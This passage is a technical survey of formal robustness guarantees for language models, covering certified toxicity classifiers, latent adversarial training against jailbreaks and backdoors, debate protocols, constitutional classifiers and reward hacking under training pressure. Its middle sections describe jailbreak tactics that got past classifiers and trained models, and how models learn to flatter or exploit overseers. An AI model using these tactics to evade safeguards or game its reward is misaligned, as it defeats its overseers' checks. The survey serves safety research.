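Several of these guarantees rely on a learned judge, so a proof about the judge would help. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, attempt one for three toxicity classifiers that they trained from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each classifier condenses a text into a list of numbers h and computes the score σ(w · h + b), where w and b are learned weights and σ is the sigmoid, which rises steadily from 0 to 1.

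Since no formula describes harmful text, the group defines harm by example. It takes the lists h for 10,000 toxic texts and encloses them in a box, rotated to align with the directions in which they vary most. To find the lowest score in the box, the verifier only has to pick the end of each coordinate's range that lowers the score. Because the sigmoid preserves order, the same point still has the lowest score after the sigmoid. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

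Every box failed, whether Kezins and colleagues used one large box or several smaller ones. They describe the failures as proven safety holes, but ordinary testing was enough to find some of them. Several of the toxic texts used to build the boxes had scores as low as 0.002, so a single box around all of them was bound to fail. The worst point in a box also may not correspond to any text a person could write.

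The second method fits one or more bell-shaped distributions to the toxic examples and calculates what share of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. The group calls this share coverage. The group tried two thresholds, one that best balances missed toxic texts against false alarms and one low enough to catch all 100 toxic test texts. Here, AUROC is the chance that a toxic text scores higher than a harmless one.

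| Classifier | AUROC | Coverage, balanced threshold | Coverage, low threshold | Harmless texts flagged, low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.956 | 55% | 100% | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 90% | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.994 | 80% | 80% | 3 of 100 |

BERT's full coverage comes at the price of flagging most harmless texts. For Llama the two thresholds are the same.

Llama was the most accurate classifier, but its representations were the hardest to enclose in a box. A box built from 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of new toxic texts, compared with 83% for GPT-2. Kezins and colleagues explain that Llama's representations of harm are spread over a wide region. This does not hurt accuracy, because the score depends only on w · h, and the representations can vary in any direction that leaves w · h unchanged. The spread does make them harder to enclose, because a box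 has to contain them in every direction.

The number of dimensions probably explains much of the difference. GPT-2's list has 768 numbers and Llama's has 4,096. For any one of these numbers, a new text has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier texts. If the numbers varied independently, a new text would land inside the whole box 86% of the time for GPT-2 and 44% for Llama. GPT-2's measured 83% is close to its predicted value, but Llama's 23% is well below the predicted 44%, so the group's explanation may also account for part of the difference.

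The coverage figures also deserve caution because they describe a fitted distribution, which may differ from real toxic text. At its threshold, Llama caught all 100 toxic test texts, yet its calculated coverage is only 80%. Its dimension was too high to fit a full distribution, so the fit ignored correlations between coordinates. The proof also starts at the last layer, so it doesn't limit how far an attacker's rewording can move h.

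### Estimates without proof

Researchers can also estimate very small probabilities without proving a bound. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated how often a prompt drawn at random from a given distribution leads to a particular rare output. They compared importance sampling, which searches for prompts that produce the output, with extrapolation from the model's activations on ordinary prompts. On small transformers, both methods did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

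Later methods apply similar ideas to larger models. According to Nazeri and colleagues, Jones and colleagues (2025) estimate rare behaviour across prompts, while Angell and colleagues (2026) use an unsafe version of a model to find rare replies. The second method weights each reply by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If a harmful reply has a 20% chance under the unsafe model and a 0.00002% chance under the real one, its weight is one in a million. The weighted average approaches the true probability as the number of samples grows, but a finite sample can give a figure far too low if the unsafe model seldom produces the kind of harm that the real model is most likely to produce.

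Estimates can reach smaller probabilities than BEAVER's upper bounds can, so they are more useful for rare harms, even though they may be wrong. They can also contribute to a proof, because adding up the exact probabilities of the distinct harmful replies an estimator finds gives a deterministic lower bound, however it found them.

### One prompt at a time

Like norm-ball certification, these methods prove a stated property and are only as useful as that property, most work on one input at a time, and loose bounds leave some inputs undecided. But the per-prompt bounds lack a norm-ball certificate's main feature, a guarantee for untested inputs. Their radius is effectively zero, so changing one character of the prompt requires a new calculation. Erase-and-check does cover many untested prompts, but its guarantee applies only to a filter's decision.

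To extend their results to more prompts, Suresh and colleagues generated thousands of adversarial prompts from templates and verified a random sample of 300 for each task. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the email prompts were risky for every model. This is useful evidence of a problem, but a similar guarantee of safety would offer little assurance against attackers, who can write prompts that no template produces. Verifying every possible prompt is infeasible, since there are more than 10^103 prompts of 20 tokens and BEAVER took about two minutes for each toxicity or coding prompt.

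A norm-ball method could in principle extend a bound from one prompt to its neighbours by limiting how far each next-token probability can move. Suppose that no log-probability changes by more than 0.1 anywhere in the ball. The probability of any 32-token reply, and so the total probability of all the bad ones, can then grow by a factor of at most e^3.2, or about 25. A bound of one in a million would become one in 40,000, which might still be acceptable. For replies of 1,000 tokens, the factor would be about 10^43, and the bound would be useless because it would exceed 1.

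## Methods and lessons that carried over to large models

Some methods and habits from research on small input changes have carried over to frontier models, but certificates have not. These methods and habits count in favour of certification only where proofs were needed to develop them, and much of the research on robustness never involved a proof.

### Attacks on internal states

To attack an image classifier, a program computes which small change to the pixels raises the loss most, applies it, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the norm ball. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) explains that this doesn't work directly on text because gradients cannot pass through the step that splits text into tokens, so researchers moved the attack to the embeddings and then to deeper layers. Latent adversarial training puts the norm ball around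 a model's activations and trains the model to behave well anywhere inside it.

Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations at some layer, and g the part that turns those activations into a reply. Each training example has a harmless reply y and a harmful reply ỹ. In the version that Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the harmful reply most likely:

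minimise loss(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

Training then adjusts the weights to reduce loss(g(f(x) + δ), y), so that the model gives the harmless reply despite the attack. The group attacked four layers at once, with a separate norm ball for each, and changed only the activations at the prompt's tokens.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3. Refusal training teaches the model to prefer refusals to harmful replies. The last column adds attacks on the embeddings and the deeper activations.

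| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Suffix found by gradient search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Another model rewrites the prompt | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Score on a general knowledge exam | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The last column combines two kinds of attack, so it doesn't show how much the deeper one contributed. The method's clearest advantage is speed. On Llama 2, it matched or beat a defence trained on real adversarial suffixes on all but one measure, using less than 1/700 as many passes through the network. It did not stop every attack. The group got past its own Llama 3 model by asking about the history of Molotov cocktails, supposedly for school, and then asking how to make one.

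The results on backdoors are more relevant to deliberate misbehaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers whenever a secret phrase appeared. They scored the answers with a model that rates safer text higher. For one phrase, the score was −6.95 before further training, −1.27 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.78 after fine-tuning with latent attacks. The model fine-tuned with latent attacks scored 3.92 when the phrase was absent. The training never used the phrase, because the attacker could produce the harmful behaviour by changing the activations directly. This is close to the aim of relaxed adversarial training, in which an adversary describes a dangerous input that it cannot produce. But the experiment was easier than that problem because the researchers knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like. It also tested only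 models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

The group also trained models to forget dangerous knowledge, then tried to restore it by retraining on just two examples. On average, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when the models had been trained to forget without latent attacks, and 59.9% when they had been trained with them, so the knowledge was still fairly easy to recover.

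None of these results comes with a certificate, and it isn't clear what one would prove, because nobody knows whether the activations that a given jailbreak produces lie inside the ball. Researchers choose the radius by trying several values, and their choices vary. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 6.0, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 2.0. These numbers mean little by themselves, because training changes f as well as g, and a change of fixed size has less effect on a model with larger activations. The norm ball is useful here as a source of hard training examples, even if it doesn't describe what attackers can do.

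### Weight norms and stable training

Lipschitz-bounded networks limit each weight matrix's spectral norm, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. Developers of large language models now control the same quantity to keep training stable. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so doubling both the query and key matrices can quadruple the score. In large training runs, scores sometimes grow until training becomes unstable. According to Newhouse and colleagues, MuonClip, an optimiser that Moonshot AI used to train a trillion-parameter model, addresses this by constraining the query and key weights directly.

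The Muon optimiser also gives an old technique a new effect. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by a factor of 1 − λη, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Muon's update has a spectral norm of at most η. A matrix with norm w therefore has a norm of at most

(1 − λη) · w + η

after the step. If w is no larger than 1/λ, neither is the result. With λ = 0.1, a matrix that starts with a norm below 10 can never exceed 10. AdamW gives no such guarantee.

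Stable training and robustness are mathematically related. Stable training requires that a small change to the weights has a small effect on the output, and robustness requires the same of a small change to the input. When training changes an early layer's weights, it also changes that layer's output, which feeds into all the later layers. A network that is insensitive to changes in its inputs is therefore easier to train.

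The evidence that any of this makes a language model safer is very thin. Newhouse and colleagues ran their robustness test on a small CIFAR-10 network, and their transformer that matched an ordinary one in performance had a Lipschitz bound of 10^264. A developer can train a model stably without coming close to a certificate, because moderate scores on the training data are enough for stable training, while a certificate needs a limit for every input.

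It is also hard to credit certification research with inventing the technique. According to Newhouse and colleagues, spectral normalization began as a way to train image generators. Robustness research did contribute. In 2017, Cisse and colleagues used a simple polynomial to make weight matrices closer to orthogonal, and Muon applies a polynomial of this kind to its updates. The two fields share tools, but large-scale training would probably have needed them anyway.

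### Sensitivity conditions in debate

In AI debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges between them. The aim is to supervise work too long or difficult for a person to check in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that, under a Lipschitz condition, a human may need to check only one step of a long piece of work.

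Suppose debater A reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Some steps need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a serious flaw. At each of these steps, A states the probability that a human rater would say yes. Debater B can stop the debate at any step it thinks is wrong, and human raters then answer that question. If their answers are close enough to A's stated probability, A wins.

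The raters can only detect errors above a certain size, so a dishonest A could misstate every probability by slightly less than that. Suppose the final answer is yes only if 1,000 separate judgements are all yes. If each judgement is certain to be yes, the final answer is too, but if each has a 99.9% chance, the chance that the final answer is yes falls to 37%, as it did for a world model with a 0.1% chance of error at each step.

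The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that

change in the probability of the final answer < K · largest change in the probability of any one judgement.

This condition applies to the whole plan and does not require the judge to answer similar questions in similar ways. K is about 1,000 for the plan that needs 1,000 yeses. It is only about 5 for a plan that takes a majority vote over 1,000 independent judgements, each with a two-thirds chance of yes, because those chances would have to fall by nearly 0.2 to reverse the result.

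The number of human answers needed grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. The proof's constants are also impractical. Even at K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million human answers to the disputed question.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use a similar condition against a different trick. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many parts so that both sides know there is an error somewhere but neither can find it. In their protocol, one debater (the prover) divides the claim into parts, and the other (the estimator) assigns each part a probability. The prover then has to say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If the prover can't find the error either, it gains almost nothing by hiding it.

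An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε. In the paper's example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. Stability matters only for usefulness, since an honest estimator can defeat false arguments without it.

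These factors multiply, as they do across the layers of a network. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) for an argument with d levels of parts. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guarantee is 1/4,096, which would be a weak signal to train on. The definition of a small change also matters here. An earlier version of the paper measured changes in conditional probabilities instead of changes in each part's overall probability, which made its main theorem wrong.

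Debate theory therefore uses the idea of bounded sensitivity, but not the methods for certifying neural networks. Newhouse and colleagues list AI safety protocols among the possible uses of Lipschitz certificates and cite work on debate. But a bound on a network's weights would not establish either condition, because both concern how a conclusion depends on judgements about its parts.

### Testing against attackers who know the defence

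The most widely applicable lesson from image classifiers is that a fair test of a defence must let the attacker study it first, because many early defences failed against attacks designed for them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also treats robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance, since systems that outperform people on average can do worse under attack than any person would.

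Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that language models have made this lesson harder to apply. An attack on an image classifier succeeded if a change of limited size produced a wrong label, and gradient search found stronger attacks than people could. With chatbots, harm has no formal definition and an attacker may type anything. Human experts still find better attacks than automated search does, so a defender cannot find the worst case just by running a program.

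Scoring the results is difficult too. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and that judge can be wrong or open to attack itself. A defence can look better than it is if it filters replies with a model similar to the judge, as with *C-SafeGen*. Companies also update their models without notice, so later researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

Rando and colleagues argue that attackers can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. This is their answer to the claim that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors because some outputs must never appear in any context. They also count latent adversarial training among the ad hoc defences, whose security nobody can quantify. For scientific work, they recommend narrow problems with exact definitions, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length.

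Safety classifiers have a more encouraging record than this argument might suggest. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models to screen prompts and replies and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on nearly all of ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

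That prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. A later version, which blocked information about chemical weapons, raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. But those attempts came from an automated test, so the results from human testing apply to the prototype and not to the version with the low refusal rate.

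Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, then attacked this kind of defence knowing how it worked. Some attackers split a question into pieces and hid them across the functions of a program. Others had the model replace chemical names with harmless words, which misled a classifier that read only the reply. The group responded with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply together with its prompt, and later put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. The table counts attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model.

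| System | Queries by attackers | Successful attacks | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Cheap classifier, then an exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The counts are so small that if the exchange classifier had been no better than the older system, attackers would still have found two or fewer successes about one time in five. The final system adds a detector that reads the model's activations. It flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in 1,700 hours nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's answers. However, such results depend heavily on who is attacking. According to a footnote, participants in the paid programme had found no such attack on the system in the table's last row, but outside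 experts did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Independent tests also suggest that attacks are becoming harder. Computer Weekly reports that the time Britain's AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models, although the institute could still bypass every system it tested. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of a reliable jailbreak. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000.

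Measuring security by the effort a successful attack takes suits these attackers better than using a radius, since it doesn't restrict the form of their prompts. But like accuracy under known attacks, this measure gives only an upper bound on security. The classifiers' designers made progress by focusing on a few harmful subjects and testing against skilled people who had an incentive to break the classifiers. Both practices fit the lessons of robustness research and required no certificate.

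### Overseers under pressure from training

Robustness would matter for AI safety even if nobody attacked a model. Developers often train a language model to produce replies that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad replies, training pushes the language model towards them. Training thus acts as a search for the reward model's mistakes, even if the language model has no intention to deceive.

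The danger is greatest when the overseer's verdict is the training signal, as with reward models and many forms of debate. It is lower for a tool that only inspects finished models, because they weren't trained to satisfy it, but some of the danger returns if developers keep retraining a model until the tool reports no problem. Being very good at a task doesn't fully protect a system. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

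This argument strengthens the case for robustness to small changes. Gilmer and colleagues objected that human attackers have little reason to keep a change small. But training can reinforce a change of any size, so if a meaningless edit raises the reward, the main model may learn to make it. A certified reward model would prevent this. Mangal and colleagues mention a related result for camera-steered machines, where researchers could formally prove that a more robust vision model made the whole system safer.

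Closing one route may achieve little, however, because the main model's replies don't have to stay inside a norm ball. As with jailbreaks written from scratch, there is no original reply to center the ball on. The model can learn to write longer answers, flatter the reader or sound certain when it is wrong.

Developers commonly limit how far training may move the main model's probabilities from their starting values, which is a kind of ball around the model's behaviour. If the overseer misjudges one in 10,000 of the original model's replies, and training makes no reply more than 100 times as likely, the overseer will misjudge at most 1% of the new replies. But changes to each token's probability multiply, as they did for bounds on harmful output, so a rise of 1% per token can make a reply of 1,000 tokens about 21,000 times as likely. The usual penalty also limits the average change rather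 than the largest one, so it wouldn't support this proof even for short replies.

Debate theory addresses the pressure more directly, since its theorems assume an opponent that is trying to win. The theorems still rely on human judgement to settle the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not resolve what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions, and a debater trained to win would learn to raise those questions.

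## What a competitive, verifiable architecture would need

Frontier models have no useful robustness certificates because no known design both predicts text as well as an ordinary transformer and has a tight bound on its output. A design that did both would have to pass six tests.

| Requirement | Test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive loss | Compute needed to match an ordinary transformer's loss | One small model matched its baseline with four times as much training text, but its Lipschitz bound was 10^264 |
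| Layer bounds that compose | Bound for the whole network, divided by its true sensitivity | About 1.4 in one small image network trained for this purpose |
| Token mixing with a known gain | Largest change in the output per unit of change in the tokens, at full context length | Exactly 1 for LipNeXt's shifts; no finite limit for standard attention |
| Cheap certificates | Running time with a certificate, divided by running time without one | About 1 for Lipschitz-bounded networks; up to 100,000 for smoothing |
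| Bounds over long replies | Largest factor by which a change to the prompt can raise the chance of a bad 1,000-token reply | No useful bound |
| Sound arithmetic | Share of certificates that survive once the proof accounts for rounding | 41% to over 99% for small 32-bit networks; none at 16 bits |

One model has to pass all six. A network that gives every input the same answer passes every test except the first.

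Layer bounds multiply, so bounds even slightly above 1 matter in a deep network. If each of 100 layers can stretch a change by 1%, the whole network can stretch it by a factor of 2.7. At 10% per layer, the factor is about 14,000. Changes in next-token log-probabilities also add up over a long reply. If the chance of a bad 1,000-token reply can at most double within the norm ball, each log-probability can move by only about 0.0007, since 1,000 such changes total 0.7 and e^0.7 is about 2.

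Token mixing may be the hardest requirement. Hu and colleagues use shifts, which preserve distances but move tokens the same way regardless of their content. A language model needs mixing that depends on content, with a gain that does not grow with the length of the text.

### How many parameters smooth fitting needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network needs many parameters if it is to fit noisy data closely and still have a small Lipschitz constant. Let n be the number of training examples, p the number of parameters and d the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the Lipschitz constant must be at least

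√(nd/p).

Keeping the model's Lipschitz constant near 1 requires about n · d parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. Fitting the data without requiring smoothness takes only about n parameters.

The proof compares the number of functions in a family with the chance that any one of them fits the data. It can be sketched for labels chosen by coin flips. In many dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it seldom matches both kinds of label. The chance that a given function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so for any of them to be likely to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

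MNIST has 60,000 training images. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In published experiments with adversarial training, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, partly because nobody knows the right effective dimension.

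For ImageNet, they estimated that good robust models need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, assuming the full collection of 14 million pictures. The standard training set for the 1,000-class task has only about 1.28 million pictures, which lowers the requirement to 2.6 billion parameters if the effective dimension is 2,000. That is close to the size of the largest LipNeXt. One published estimate puts ImageNet's effective dimension at only about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 50 million. We therefore cannot use the law to determine whether today's certified networks are too small.

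The law is even harder to apply to language models because it covers only models whose training error is below the noise level. Text is very noisy in this sense, since many next words are usually plausible, and large models see much of their training text only a few times. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the law's conclusion, but training a large network and then compressing it into a small one does not.

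Later work has extended the law to more cases. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) covers data with more extreme values, under an extra condition on the family of networks, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to the losses used for classification. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption about how the data are spread out. It shows that for the worst possible data, the required Lipschitz constant grows like n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension of the data, however many parameters the network has. With a million examples, n^(1/d) is about 4 in ten dimensions but only about 1.15 in a hundred.

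### Why existence does not give trainability

The law sets a minimum size but does not establish whether an accurate and robust classifier exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that one exists for common image datasets because images of different classes are far apart. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label.

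| Data set | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures.

If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a simple rule that assigns each picture x to the class with the nearest member is accurate and robust. The distance from x to the correct class is 0, and the distance to every other class is at least 2r. Changing x changes each distance by at most the size of the change, so the correct class remains the nearest for any change smaller than r. The same bound provides a certificate of robustness. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or 27 grey levels, compared with the usual target of 8 grey levels.

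The difficulty is that the rule needs every possible picture of every class. With only the training pictures, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which makes many mistakes on photographs. Prach and Lampert calculated how much data would make such a classifier reliable. If some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of δ on a scale from 0 to 1, then

37 · (1/δ)^d

examples, with 1/δ rounded up, are enough for 99% accuracy under changes of half that size. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values, even δ = 0.5 gives about 10^926 examples. Better learning methods may need far fewer, but Prach and Lampert's example with the arbitrary table of labels shows that in the worst case every method needs exponentially many.

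Yang and colleagues found the same gap in trained networks. Networks trained with the most robust methods did much better on training pictures than on new ones, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the difference. A useful certificate also requires training to find a network that a certifier can analyse.

For text, even the existence argument fails if edits measure distance, because a single edit can reverse the correct response.

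### What relaxations cannot prove

The simplifications that bound propagation relies on are called relaxations, and their errors can remain however well a developer trains the network. Suppose that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and a network computes the larger of the two as

b + ReLU(a − b).

The true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the ReLU term and b separately, each by 1, which gives an upper bound of 2. The tightest method that treats each ReLU separately replaces the ReLU with the line (a − b + 1)/2, which gives an upper bound of 1.5. Checking the cases a ≥ b and a < b separately gives the exact answer, but this becomes too slow in large networks.

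Rewriting the network does not always help. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) describes three points on a line for which interval arithmetic cannot prove every robustness claim consistent with the data, whichever ReLU network is used. The theorem assumes that proofs are required for balls that come arbitrarily close to the boundary between classes, which is more than most applications need.

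Their result for networks with one hidden layer is less demanding. It considers points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and requires robustness within a distance α of each. Interval arithmetic cannot prove this for any such network once there are 2/α + 5 points, rounded up. With α = 0.5, it fails at nine points, even though neighbouring balls are one unit apart and a network with one hidden layer can classify all nine points robustly. Greater depth helps. Mirman and colleagues cite earlier proofs that networks with two or more hidden layers can approximate the right function and remain easy to analyse.

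More precise relaxations have limits too. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that more precise relaxations allow exact analysis of more functions of a single input, but that methods treating each ReLU separately still fail on some simple functions of several inputs. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that even methods that treat several ReLUs together are incomplete for general networks. They become complete if the designer adds a moderate number of specially chosen ReLUs, or if the verifier splits the set of inputs into suitable pieces. These results are a good argument for designing the network and its verifier together.

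Lipschitz-bounded networks have no known barrier of this kind. Brau and colleagues describe a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. It is not known whether this holds for functions with many outputs, such as a language model, which has one output for each token in its vocabulary.

### Sound arithmetic

Power iteration, a common algorithm for estimating Lipschitz bounds, repeatedly multiplies a random vector by a weight matrix and its transpose, then measures how much the matrix stretches the result. A certificate requires the greatest stretch the matrix can produce. The measured stretch cannot exceed that maximum and is usually smaller, so the algorithm usually underestimates the bound.

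Gram iteration approaches a matrix's greatest stretch from above. Each step replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the greatest stretch. After n steps, the method takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the current matrix's greatest stretch, and then takes the square root n more times to undo the squaring. The table shows both methods on a matrix that leaves one direction unchanged and scales the other by 0.9, so the correct answer is 1.

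| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |

In a network with ten such layers, stopping power iteration after three steps gives a product of 0.81, and every certified radius comes out 24% too large.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, used Gram iteration in a certifier written in Dafny, a language that checks proofs about its programs. While preparing it, they found several faults in an existing certifier. That program used power iteration and added a billionth to each vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid division by zero. When weights are tiny, the added amount can exceed the length, which shrinks the estimated constant.

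This fault produced the false certified accuracy of 98.42% on MNIST. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary network and doubled those of the next, which does not change what the network computes. Attacks within the certified radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. A separate fault made the program certify any input whose class scores were all equal, even though such an input lies on a decision boundary.

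On a network trained to be robust, the verified certifier certified 95.74% of MNIST images at radius 0.3, almost as many as the unverified program's 95.76%. Computing the Lipschitz bounds was slow because the certifier used exact fractions. It took 17 minutes for that network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Each image then took about 8 milliseconds to certify.

Using exact fractions removes rounding from the certifier but not from the network. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* how an attacker can exploit rounding. Their attack finds the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, moves the input that way by almost exactly the certified radius, and tries many neighbouring values that a computer can represent. If rounding has made the radius slightly too large, one of these values may cross the boundary. With ordinary software measuring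 the size of the change, the attack succeeded on up to 15% of inputs for an MNIST network certified by a leading verifier. It still succeeded, but less often, when the measurement allowed for its own rounding. Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a reliable fix because the error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues instead recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds in the safe direction.

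These errors are usually tiny. In ordinary 32-bit networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for test images at the standard radii. But an attacker who controls the weights could enlarge the errors. Murray showed this by adding a million to every value in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracting the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps nearly cancel, but the large numbers cause large rounding errors. Accuracy hardly changed, but 24 certified test images had adversarial examples at the standard radius. The same method refuted 370 certificates on CIFAR-10.

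Murray's own check certifies an input only if

margin − K · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

Here K bounds how fast the margin can change, E₁ bounds the rounding error at the input itself, and E₂ bounds it everywhere in the ball. Including the two error terms reduced the certified share from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST and from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Comparing the network with a 64-bit copy before deployment recovered about half of the CIFAR-10 loss. The check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found.

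The error limits are useful only if the number of inputs to each layer, multiplied by the largest relative rounding error, is far below 1. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, this product is 0.0002 in the 32-bit format, 2 in the common 16-bit format and 16 in bfloat16. However, chips often multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits, and Murray suggests that a theory of this mixed arithmetic could make certification possible. The present theory also excludes activation functions that round their results, such as softmax.

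Low precision is a smaller problem in training than in the deployed model, since a certificate depends only on the finished weights and not on how they were trained. A developer can train in bfloat16, measure the final matrices in high precision and include any excess in K. If each of LipNeXt's 64 matrices stretched vectors by 0.1% too much, K would rise by about 7%.

The certifier by Tobler and colleagues is verified but assumes that the network never rounds. Murray's theory accounts for rounding and has machine-checked proofs, but the program that applies it is unverified Python. The effort needed to combine the two may soon be less of an obstacle. Tobler and colleagues cite experience that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, but Murray, working alone, developed the formal proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT and audited the definitions and main theorems.

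### A verified component around the model

A developer can avoid certifying the whole model by placing a small verified component between it and the world. Similarly, Tobler and colleagues verify a short program that checks results, rather than verifying the complicated process that produces them, so the verification effort depends on the size of the checker.

For a vehicle, the component could be a controller that brakes whenever the distance to an obstacle falls to the stopping distance, v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the braking rate. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. The proof holds whatever the main network does, but it assumes that the measured distance is right, and the measurement may come from another neural network. Formally verified components withstood attacks on a crewed helicopter, which is evidence that the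 approach works for ordinary software.

Text filters and detectors are harder to verify because their output has to depend on what the text means, and existing certificates for them, such as those from erase-and-check, cover only narrow sets of inputs. The main weakness of verified components is that they protect only the channel or property that someone managed to define.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the model

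Knowledge of how a model works could also shorten the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tests this on small one-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. Running the model on every list would prove its accuracy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with their length. With 64 possible numbers, there are 17 million lists of length four and more than 10^36 of length twenty.

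These models work by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that receives the most. A proof can therefore check that larger numbers receive more attention and that copying works, then bound how much everything else in the weights can affect the output. The group wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

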